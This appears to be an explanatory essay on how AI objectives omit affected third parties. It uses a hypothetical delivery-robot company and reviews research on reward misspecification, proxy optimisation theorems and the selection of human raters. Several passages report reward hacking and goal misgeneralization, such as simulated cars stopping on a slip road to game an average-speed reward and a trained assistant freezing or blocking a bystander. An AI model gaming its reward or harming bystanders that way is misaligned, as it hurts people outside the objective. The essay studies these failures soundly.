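# Omitted stakeholders as a source of misspecified objectives in AI systems

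## What does it mean to leave a stakeholder out of an AI system's objective?

The objective of an AI system is whatever its developers build or train it to achieve. An objective can suit the people who ordered the system and the people who use it but leave out others the system affects, such as neighbours, patients, pedestrians or animals. Those left out may fare badly without anyone having decided that they should, because the system's score is the same whether they do well or badly. Two fields are relevant to this problem. AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it concerns objectives that go wrong. Researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do and for whom, have studied overlooked people since the 1990s.

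This section uses a hypothetical delivery company to illustrate its definitions. The company runs forty robots that take parcels along the pavements of a small town, day and night. Between jobs the robots wait in Mill Lane, a narrow street close to most of the customers, where their motors and warning beeps wake the residents.

### Three forms of objective

The simplest kind of objective is a hand-written reward function, a formula that scores a system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that raise its score. The delivery company might award one point for each parcel that arrives on time and subtract fifty for each collision. Such formulas usually stand in for something harder to measure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks of different sizes to control self-driving cars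 joining a simulated motorway. The aim was short commutes, but the reward was based on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. The far more numerous cars on the main road no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the stopped cars made the average commute longer.

No such formula captures what makes an answer helpful, so developers of language models often train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes a variant in which another AI model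 does the comparing, and the reward takes on that model's blind spots. If the delivery company trained a reward model on its dispatchers' comparisons of route logs, the residents of Mill Lane would influence the scores only if a dispatcher happened to think of them.

Developers can also set down in prose how a model should behave, and train it to comply. One such written specification is the Model Spec, the public description of how OpenAI wants its models to act. The company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One of the five, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A phrase that broad covers the residents of Mill Lane without naming them, and only experiments can show whether it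 changes what a model does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, picks out another change that bears on outsiders. The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects moved from the root level, which only OpenAI's document can set, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. (Mowshowitz regrets the move, but also passes on an AI model's opinion that it alters little in practice.)

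### When a difference becomes a misspecification

A proxy objective is the objective a system actually receives, such as a reward function, a reward model or a written specification, as opposed to the one its designers, or society, would endorse on reflection. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that may never make its turn at a busy junction because its designers encoded safe driving as always giving way.

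A difference between the two objectives need not do any harm, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, makes the point with a line of algebra. Let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving. Let $G_H(\pi)$ be its value by the intended standard and $G_S(\pi)$ its value by the standard the system received. If

$$G_S(\pi) = a\,G_H(\pi) + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

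with the same $a$ and $b$ for every policy, the two sets of numbers can disagree throughout and still rank every policy in the same order. The same policies come out on top. The objective has a defect when at least one policy that scores highest under $G_S$ is unacceptable by the intended standard.

Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outputs. Under this definition, a reward is misspecified even if it only swaps the ranking of two terrible routes that no robot would ever take. A narrower definition is more useful for tracing harm. It counts a difference between the proxy objective and the intended one as a misspecification only when the difference changes which behaviour scores best.

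### From users to stakeholders

*Stakeholders in Requirements Engineering* (Glinz and Wieringa, 2007) defines a stakeholder as a person or organisation that influences a system's requirements or is affected by the system. The word originally meant the person who held the bets in a game. The standard glossary of software engineering terms did not list it in 1990, but in 1993 Linda Macaulay applied it to everyone who stood to gain or lose from a proposed change. Engineers had found "client", "customer" and "user" too specific. The residents of Mill Lane, for example, are none of the three. A requirement is a stated condition that a system must meet, such as "no robot waits in a residential street after ten at night". Elicitation is the work of finding out requirements from people, documents and observation.

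Their list of stakeholders to look for includes users, operators, developers, funders, regulators and "negative stakeholders", the people a system harms. They advise rating each role as critical, major or minor by how much neglecting it would affect the project or the system. Residents with no power to stop the robots would therefore be rated minor, no matter how much sleep they lost.

Researchers still disagree about who counts as a stakeholder. Stakeholder analysis began in theories of the firm, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which applies it to AI supply chains, requires that a stakeholder have something at risk. Value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, also counts the many people affected by a system they never interact with. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether this makes everyone a stakeholder in a public-facing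 AI system. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Ziems, Zhao and colleagues list patients, families, insurers and hospital administrators as stakeholders in a tool that helps doctors take notes, and admit that a full list can seem impossible. They have no formula for choosing among stakeholders, but suggest asking who lacks a voice in the design, who is most likely to be harmed, and who might benefit by accident.

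Here, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect an AI system or be affected by it, whether or not they use it. Finding overlooked stakeholders requires this broad definition, because a narrow one would exclude the people who were overlooked.

Some stakeholders are principals, parties whose instructions or wishes an AI system should serve. In economics, a principal designs incentives for an agent whose actions it sees only imperfectly, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that writing reward functions closely resembles that problem. OpenAI's models have several principals. Newsroom America reports that the company sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work. A third party is anyone affected by the system who is not a principal (some papers say bystander, non-user or indirect stakeholder). The delivery company and its customers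 are principals, while the people trying to sleep in Mill Lane are third parties. Their lost sleep is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision or transaction that caused it.

### The omitted class, and a test

An omitted class is a group of affected parties whose interests appear nowhere in the objective, the training data that define it, or its constraints. If the company's reward function has no term for noise but a hard rule bars robots from residential streets at night, the residents are not an omitted class.

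"Class" is best read as a role. According to Glinz and Wieringa, engineers often list stakeholders by role too. A resident of Mill Lane may be a customer at noon, whose parcel earns a point, and a pedestrian at six, whom the collision penalty protects. At four in the morning the same person is kept awake by an idling robot, and the objective contains nothing for that role. Principals can be left out in the same way. For example, a deaf customer gains little from a robot that announces itself with a chime.

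Nearly every objective omits somebody, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explicitly states that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe. Its argument implies a working test: would adding a term for the omitted group change which behaviour scores best?

Suppose that waiting in Mill Lane gets 400 parcels a day delivered on time but wakes thirty people, while waiting at the depot gets 392 delivered on time and wakes nobody. If the objective counts one point per on-time parcel, the lane scores higher. If it also subtracts $w$ points for each person woken, the lane scores $400 - 30w$ and the depot scores 392, so the depot scores higher once $w$ exceeds $8/30$, or about 0.27. The omission therefore matters to anyone who thinks waking a person is worse than losing about a quarter of an on-time delivery. More generally, if an alternative lowers the original score by $\Delta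 G$ and improves the omitted group's welfare by $\Delta u$, adding the group to the objective favours that alternative once $w > \Delta G / \Delta u$. If the depot had been the better base for deliveries anyway, it would have scored higher with or without the penalty, and the residents would have slept undisturbed even though the objective left them out.

The test's result holds only for one set of available actions and one environment, so the test needs repeating if the company gives the robots new permissions or the customers move. It also needs a value for $w$, which cannot be calculated. Choosing one requires a view about standing, the status of being someone whose interests ought to count, and people disagree about who has it. Some classes of stakeholder, such as infants in the lane or hedgehogs that cross it at night, cannot report how they fare and would need a surrogate, someone who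 speaks for them. A positive result shows a fault in the objective but does not establish what the robots will do, because permissions or other safeguards may keep them out of the lane, and a trained system may not maximise the score it trained on.

### Five problems that look like omission

Robots could end up idling in Mill Lane for reasons that call for quite different repairs.

| Problem | At the delivery company | Repair |
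|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody thought of the residents, and no term, data or rule concerns them | Find the residents, then add a term or a rule |
| Too little weight | The reward function subtracts 0.01 points for each person woken | Raise the weight |
| Bad measurement | The noise term counts complaints in the customers' app | Measure noise in the lane itself |
| Deliberate exclusion | Managers considered the residents and ruled that their sleep was no concern of the company | Contest the ruling |
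| Hearing and overruling | Managers heard the residents, weighed their sleep against night deliveries of medicine, and kept the lane | Contest the balance, or accept it |
| A different learned goal | The noise penalty is correct, but the robots learned to avoid parked cars, which lined every residential street in training; Mill Lane is too narrow for parking | Change the training |

Leaving a stakeholder out of an objective is arithmetically the same as giving them a weight of zero, but it is harder to notice than a low weight. A reviewer can see a weight of 0.01 and object to it, whereas nothing in the formula shows that a term is missing. Existing classifications of bad rewards don't emphasize this difference. Pan and colleagues sort the ones they study into misweighting (the right considerations in the wrong proportions), ontological errors (a different measure of the same concept) and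 errors of scope (measurement over too small an area). One of their rewards, for a program that sets pandemic restrictions, ignores political cost. They classify this as an ontological error, although the reward contains no other measure of political cost. Their example of scope is closer to omitting a class of stakeholders: a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

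When measurement is bad, the data include the people but record the wrong number for them. Shen and colleagues cite healthcare algorithms that use a patient's predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient is, which can understate illness in minority groups whose unequal access to care keeps spending low. A poor enough measure can amount to leaving people out. If few residents of Mill Lane have the customers' app, their complaint count stays near zero whatever the robots do, so the noise term protects almost nobody.

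Deliberate exclusion can produce exactly the same formula as omission. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) tries out a definition that restricts stakeholders to parties with a moral or contractual claim. This excludes the owner of a for-profit prison, even if a technology would heavily affect the owner's business. The resulting objective might be identical to one written by people who had never thought about prison owners. Overruling can have the same effect if the managers hear the residents out and then write no noise term. The formula fits the definition of an omitted class in each of these cases, but the mistake is an omission only if nobody who shaped the objective considered the class and decided against it, which only records of those decisions can establish. Better elicitation would help residents whom nobody thought of, but it would do much less for those the managers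 had already heard, because that disagreement is about whether the residents have standing or how to balance their interests against others.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it had a partner that always took the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced that partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, still avoiding obstacles skilfully but repeatedly incurring penalties. Adding a term to the reward would not have helped, since the reward was already correct.

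Both faults can occur in one system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and that complicates any diagnosis. If the company's engineers find that the noise penalty in the code is correct, they could put the robots in a simulated Mill Lane and line it with parked cars. If adding the cars makes the robots leave the lane, while the number of people asleep there stays the same, the robots learned to avoid cars instead of learning to let people sleep.

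## What does optimisation do to a party that the objective leaves out?

The delivery company's objective has no term for the residents of Mill Lane, but its robots are likely to harm them more often than help them, because their quiet street is a useful place to wait near the customers. Each robot that waits there raises the score a little, and the residents' lost sleep does not lower it. An optimiser, meaning any process that searches for higher-scoring behaviour, will keep sending robots there as long as doing so raises the score at all. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

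### The exchange as a theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises this warning in a model with one human and one robot. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, one for each attribute the human cares about. The human's utility $U(s)$ increases with each attribute. But the attributes compete for limited resources, so a cost function $C(s)$ also increases with each attribute, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$.

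The human cannot write down everything that matters, so the robot receives a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes the human cares about and increases with each of those $J$. The robot changes the world gradually and, in the long run, maximises the proxy. In one illustration, the robot is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Utility, the sum of all four, rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

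By their first theorem, if the state of the world settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value.

To prove this, suppose the world has settled with some unnamed attribute $k$ still above its floor. Lowering $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on $k$, but it reduces the cost and so frees some of the resource. That resource can be used to raise a named attribute by a small amount $\delta$. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the world had not settled at the highest score. This argument does not depend on how much $k$ contributes to utility, so the robot would run $k$ down to its floor even if the human cared about it more than everything else combined.

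Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reaching the floor need not be a disaster. Their second theorem addresses how low utility can fall. It requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that for any level of utility $u$, moving far enough in any direction leads either to an impossible state or to one worse than $u$. Under that condition, utility eventually drops to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough. This is because, among the possible states at least as good as $u$, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the same exchange of lowering the unnamed attribute a little further and raising a named one gives a score that no state in the set can match, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy has to leave the set.

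In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the first theorem but finds two faults with the second. One fault is that it shows only that optimisation would be terrible if the floors were low, and they might not be. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is $x + y$, the proxy counts only $x$, neither feature can fall below zero, and $2^x + 2^y$ cannot exceed 20. Maximising the proxy gives a true value of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that began at $x = y = 3$, with a value of 6, but a gain for one that began at $x = y = 2$, with a value of 4. The other fault is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad life can get.

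Neth's replacement is a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its floor today and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Combined with the first theorem, this implies that full optimisation leaves things worse than they were at the start. The condition doesn't establish the size of the loss, but people can debate whether it holds in a particular case. For example, they can consider whether the town would be worse off than it is now if nobody in Mill Lane slept, however promptly the parcels came.

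These results describe the long run and do not show how quickly the damage occurs. A reviewer of the paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020) thought the model was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement-learning problem, and noted that the paper had no empirical results. The paper is best read as explaining why harm happens when its assumptions hold.

### From attributes to people

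Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the values of a single human and leave aggregating several people's preferences to future work. Reading each attribute as the welfare of one class of people therefore goes beyond their paper. Neth explicitly allows for this reading, saying that one feature might be one person's well-being and another feature somebody else's. Neth also compares the features to agents bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, and the proxy to a deal that would suit only some of them.

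This reading makes several assumptions. The most demanding is that, at the limit of what is possible, making one class better off always uses up something that would have benefited another. That is plausible for kerb space in Mill Lane, but much less so in a town where some changes would still benefit everybody. The robots must also be able to change each class's welfare separately, which gets harder when a resident is also a customer. Finally, the classes named in the objective must not care about the one left out. If customers stopped ordering from a company that kept their neighbours awake, the residents' sleep would affect the score through the customers.

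Adding up welfare across classes requires a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss, which Neth's model assumes is available. It also presupposes that the omitted class has standing. The first theorem needs neither assumption. Neth points out that its proof requires the proxy and the cost to rise with the features, but not the true utility. So someone who thinks it meaningless to compare a customer's convenience with a resident's sleep can still accept that the residents will end up at their floor. Only the further claim that the outcome is worse overall depends on such a comparison.

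### Twelve units and three classes

In a small example, twelve units of a resource are split among classes A, B and C. Each class's welfare is the square root of its share, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. (In terms of welfare, this is a sum of attributes under a cap on the sum of their squares, as in the recommendation example.) Total welfare is highest when each class gets four units, which gives each a welfare of 2 and a total of 6.

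If the objective omits C, the split that maximises $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ is 6, 6, 0, which leaves C with nothing. The proxy rises from 4 to 4.90, so anyone watching the score sees an improvement of more than a fifth. Total welfare falls from 6 to 4.90.

Suppose instead that the designers remember C but have little idea how much weight to give it. At the best split, moving a tiny amount of the resource between classes must leave the score unchanged, so the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. Giving C a weight of one half produces shares of 5.33, 5.33 and 1.33.

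| Weight on C | Shares of A, B and C | C's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.33, 5.33, 1.33 | 1.15 | 5.77 |
| 0.1 | 5.97, 5.97, 0.06 | 0.24 | 5.13 |
| 0 (omitted) | 6, 6, 0 | 0 | 4.90 |

Giving C half the correct weight still recovers about four fifths of the total loss, because C's last units matter most. Taking the first of C's four units and splitting it between A and B lowers C's welfare by 0.27 and raises their combined welfare by 0.24. Taking the last unit lowers C's welfare by 1.00 and raises theirs by 0.21. That last unit accounts for almost three quarters of the fall in total welfare, and even a modest weight on C is enough to keep C from losing it.

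At half weight, C loses two thirds of its resources and 42% of its welfare. Gains for A and B offset most of that welfare loss in the total.

These results depend heavily on the square root. If welfare were equal to the share, the total would be 12 however the units were divided, so omitting C would redistribute welfare without reducing the total. But giving C half weight would then do nothing for C, because every unit would still score higher with A or B. Including an overlooked class with a rough weight is therefore likely to help where its members suffer most from losing the last of something, such as sleep or safety, and much less likely to where each unit lost hurts about as much as the one before.

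### When omission does little harm

In some circumstances a class can be missing from an objective and come to little harm. One is when its interests move together with those of the people the objective includes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give this idea a precise form. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of those features. All of a model's choices then boil down to one list of numbers, its impact $\psi$, which records how far the model pushes each feature up or down compared with choosing between the options at random. If $\theta_n$ is the list of weights that person $n$ puts on the features, that person's welfare, again compared with random choice, is

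$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi,$$

the sum of each weight times the matching impact.

Suppose the delivery robots have an impact of $+3$ on punctual parcels and $-2$ on quiet. A customer across town who cares only about parcels, with weights $(1, 0)$, gains 3. A resident of Mill Lane who never orders anything and cares only about quiet, with weights $(0, 1)$, loses 2. A neighbour who orders every day and values both equally, with weights $(1, 1)$, gains 1, even though the objective leaves out quiet. Each person gains if their preferences point broadly the same way as the impact, whether or not the company consulted them.

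How much people agree seems to vary by subject. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from real choices in four domains. People mostly wanted the same things, with different intensity, on allocating kidneys and distributing donated food. They wanted opposite things on trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save in an accident) and on language models' answers. Among 2,387 people who had compared such answers, some did worse than they would have under random choice, even when the objective was the welfare of the whole group. If that can happen to people the objective counts, people it omits can hardly expect to do well by chance in such a domain. However, the data consist of judgements about how decisions should go, which may differ from the interests of those the decisions affect.

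Agreement can also break down as optimisation proceeds. If the robots had replaced noisy delivery vans, each extra robot would at first have made deliveries faster and Mill Lane quieter, and a survey would have found customers and residents in complete agreement. Once the vans had gone, the quickest remaining way to save time would have been for robots to wait in the lane. Neth makes the general point that correlations are fragile under optimisation, and sees an explanation in the first theorem, since the proxy and what it omits stop rising together once raising one means reducing the other. A correlation in past data is therefore weak evidence that an omitted class is safe.

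Omission also does less damage when the omitted class shares no resource with anybody in the objective. If four of the twelve units sat in a separate pot that only C could use, maximising the welfare of A and B would give them four each and leave C's four alone. The exchange in the proof is impossible because A and B could not use anything taken from C. Even then, C is protected only from harm that would benefit A or B, and a wasteful robot could still harm C. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume an "efficient" robot, one that wastes nothing, to exclude a worst case in which it destroys a huge amount of an unnamed attribute for a minute gain in a named one. Shared resources are also easy to miss. A flower bed beside the pavement becomes one when a robot can save two seconds on a parcel delivery by driving across it.

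Weak optimisation also helps by stopping before it does the damage. Suppose the twelve units start out split 2, 2, 8 among A, B and C, so that C is better off than the others and total welfare is 5.66. An optimiser that omits C shifts units to A and B. Total welfare rises to 6 when the shares reach 4, 4, 4, then falls towards 4.90 as they approach 6, 6, 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of the initial rise. If the proxy includes the attributes for which a unit of resource currently does the most good, and the robot is efficient, then any sufficiently small change that raises the proxy also raises utility.

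*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Its model includes a parameter for optimisation pressure, which sets how far an agent may depart from default behaviour in pursuit of its proxy. The defaults are the best policies that could be chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. As long as some defaults turn out better than others, some proxy at some level of pressure beats the defaults on average, however little information about those wishes the designer can convey. At maximum pressure, under the paper's other assumptions, the outcome is catastrophic unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information. The first result shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and doesn't guarantee that a proxy already written without considering C is suitable.

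The motorway simulation of Pan and colleagues fits this pattern, since only the larger networks learned to stop cars on the slip road. But weak optimisation protects the total much better than it protects the omitted class. In the 2, 2, 8 example, C loses from the first unit, even while total welfare is rising, so stopping early only limits how much C loses.

### A bystander on a grid

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an AI assistant that learns to help one person, the user, while another, the bystander, goes about their business in the same space. The assistant's training never takes account of the bystander.

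The researchers track what happens to the bystander with a measure called empowerment, which captures how much a person's actions influence where they end up. Formally, it is the mutual information between a person's next $H$ actions and the state that follows,

$$E^H(s) = I(A_{0:H-1}; S_H \mid S_0 = s),$$

or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. If four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, one step of empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If boxes block every move, it is zero. The measure requires no knowledge of what the person wants. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps counting for less, is lower than it would be with a reference assistant.

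Their theorem gives a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. A trade-off action is one that, compared with the reference assistant, raises the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be the extra amount of such actions that the trained assistant takes, and let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the bystander's gains from everything else. If $\eta\,\delta_B > \varepsilon$, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For example, if $\eta$ is 5 and each action lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, the loss is at least 1 bit, and smaller gains elsewhere cannot offset it. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, because $\varepsilon$ covers every offsetting effect by definition. Still, it usefully draws attention to how often the assistant takes trade-off actions. Even if many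 are available, the bystander will be fine if the assistant seldom takes them.

The simulated worlds are five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, score a point on arrival and receive a new goal. Neither can walk through a box. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The least capable could only push boxes next to it, while the most capable could move any box from anywhere and freeze the bystander for three steps. They trained each kind with two objectives, one rewarding the user's empowerment and the other rewarding progress towards the user's inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

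| What the assistant can do | Objective: user's empowerment | Objective: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the objectives could easily be chance for the two weaker assistants, but it is far too large to be chance for the two stronger ones. The layouts were the same under both objectives, so the difference must come from what the assistants learned to do.

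The clearest example is the assistant's ability to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. An assistant maximising the user's empowerment gains less from freezing, because the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. Neither objective has a term for the bystander's welfare, yet the rates are 96% for the first and 27% for the second, so knowing that an objective omits someone is not enough to predict how they will fare.

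Greater capability was sometimes better for the bystander. Among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box instead of only adjacent ones. The researchers guess that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and so gets in the bystander's way less often. This is compatible with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which assumes a fixed set of possible states and describes what happens as a robot optimises harder within it. New abilities can change the set, and some of the new options may suit everyone.

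The rates of 27% to 96% mix bystanders whom the assistant harmed with bystanders whom it merely failed to help, because the reference assistant acts at random. The program that generated the layouts starts by boxing the user in, so the assistant has to move things to help. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant learned to leave the box where it was because the user's goal never appeared there. An assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. The bystander therefore lost empowerment relative to that baseline, but may have lost nothing relative to having no assistant. Other cases were plainly harmful, such as one in which an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

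The estimate of empowerment is also rougher than the definition. The program tries each possible first move, lets everyone, including the assistant, act at random for the next two steps, and measures how much information the first move gives about the person's final position. The estimate therefore reflects the assistant's arrangement of the boxes more accurately than what the assistant would do next.

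In a separate set of layouts, Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the objective at equal weight. Among the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done damage, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and showed no significant change in the rest. The user's reward fell, so, as with the twelve units, including the omitted party left less for the others.

The researchers acknowledge that a grid of 25 squares is very different from a hospital or an office. Their simulated bystanders also never adapt, so one whose way is blocked keeps trying to reach the same square. Real residents of Mill Lane could complain to the council or put their bins in the robots' way, and the experiments do not show how much that would help them.

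## At which steps of building an AI system does a class of people drop out?

Developers build an AI system's objective in stages, from the client's first request to the complaints that arrive after release, and a class of people can drop out at any stage. Suppose a software firm trains a language model to advise delivery companies, and a dispatcher asks it where forty robots should wait between jobs. The model could recommend Mill Lane, where the robots would wake residents, or the depot, where they would wake nobody but deliver slightly fewer parcels on time. Its answer depends on decisions its developers made months earlier, most of which weren't about where robots should wait or whether they would wake anyone.

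### The brief and what the system represents

The firm's clients want their parcels delivered on time, so its brief specifies accurate plans that a dispatcher can use. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that a designer may think of fetching coffee as a single task when not harming the people in the break room is a second one. Clients don't ask for that second task because they take it for granted.

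Public bodies write more careful briefs than most, but even theirs focus on the people a system is meant to serve. Shen and colleagues examine two checklists for governments buying AI systems, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. The Forum's checklist calls for data "representative of the population that the AI solution will address". For the delivery robots, that population is the customers. The Canadian checklist also requires monitoring for unintentional outcomes, which could include effects on the neighbours, but someone still has to decide which outcomes to monitor.

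Companies that build general-purpose language models set the models' objectives themselves. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documents behind six families of models and found that all the developers aim for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The documents often leave it unclear who chose these aims, and rarely specify which takes priority when they conflict. Harmlessness could cover third parties, and some published specifications do mention people outside the conversation. But without a stated priority, the aim gives those people little protection when the answer most helpful to the user would harm them.

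Developers also decide what the system represents. A reward model for a language model typically scores an answer using only the text of the prompt and the answer. If neither mentions the residents of Mill Lane, the residents can affect the score only if the reward model has learned to associate idling robots with sleepless neighbours. Similarly, the software of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The limits are easier to see when the data come as a list of features. The kidney-allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed describe each patient by five features: elderly dependants, years of life gained, obesity, weekly working hours and years of waiting. A respondent who thought that a patient's young children should count had no way to show it.

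### Questions and candidate answers

The firm now collects prompts and has a model write several answers to each for people to compare. Raters can choose only among these answers, which limits what the firm can learn from their choices.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how tight this limit is in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw everyday prompts with four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preferences.

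In one of the researchers' examples, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, raters can't compare the two kinds, so their ratings won't show that some people prefer the religious one. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included at least one answer that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers at once, representing diverse values, raised that to 60%, and standard training methods then learned the missing preferences much better.

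The same limit applies to third parties. If all the candidate answers to the dispatcher's question recommend residential streets, even a considerate rater cannot choose one that recommends the depot. Asking for diverse values might help, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on differences between the people choosing, not on whether it produces answers that spare third parties.

### Who gives the judgements

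Early chatbots learned from thousands of workers at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote sample replies and scored the chatbots' replies. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on professionals who can define good work in their fields. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which also mentions doctors and engineers. Mercor, one of the main suppliers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that they include people facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

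Companies that supply expert graders select people who know how to do a job, and these are often not the people the job affects. A lawyer who grades a model's eviction letters knows what a landlord needs from such a letter. Some lawyers are also tenants, but the companies don't select them for that experience.

Raters may also know little about the system they are shaping. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a former journalist who goes by Katya. In her first project for Mercor, she and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Managers referred to the company behind the model only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. A rater in that position can hardly work out whom the model will affect. In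 her next project she graded real conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. The criteria included how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable, both of which concern the user.

Quality controls remove more people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 judgements from raters who all had to have English as their first language. For work in Polish, *PLLuM* (2025) chose outside raters through competitive procurement and a qualification task, then put all raters through a calibration phase before they began. Calibration makes judgements more consistent, but it may also teach raters not to raise unusual objections that are correct.

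Recruiting people with relevant experience is difficult because screening questions can misclassify them. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers recruited 104 raters to judge material about immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality, aiming for half with personal experience of the issue and half without. When asked directly, seven of the 52 people in the second group reported such experience, mostly because the screening questions had defined it more narrowly. A developer who relies on screening categories can also make the opposite mistake and believe that a class is represented among the raters when it is not.

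Outsiders can seldom check who the raters are. Chalkidis found that companies are fairly open about the format of their rating tasks but disclose little about raters' backgrounds or how they are selected and trained. Companies also increasingly rely on judgements from AI models, which work from a written list of aims. An omission from that list affects every judgement, whereas one of several human raters might have noticed it.

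### Whose side the rater takes

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can miss third parties, because a rater comparing two answers usually judges them as the user would. Someone who reads the two plans for the robots will probably picture the dispatcher's problem and prefer the plan that delivers more parcels, and even a rater who lives on a street like Mill Lane might do the same. The residents' loss enters the data only if the rater thinks of it and decides that it outweighs the extra parcels.

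Little direct evidence shows how often raters think of outsiders, but their instructions give some indication. Zhang and colleagues later collected 233,319 comparisons for a public dataset and told the raters, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." This instruction suits a project meant to record how people's own preferences differ. Raters can still care about a neighbour's sleep, but the instruction discourages them from acting as a surrogate and reporting what the neighbour would say.

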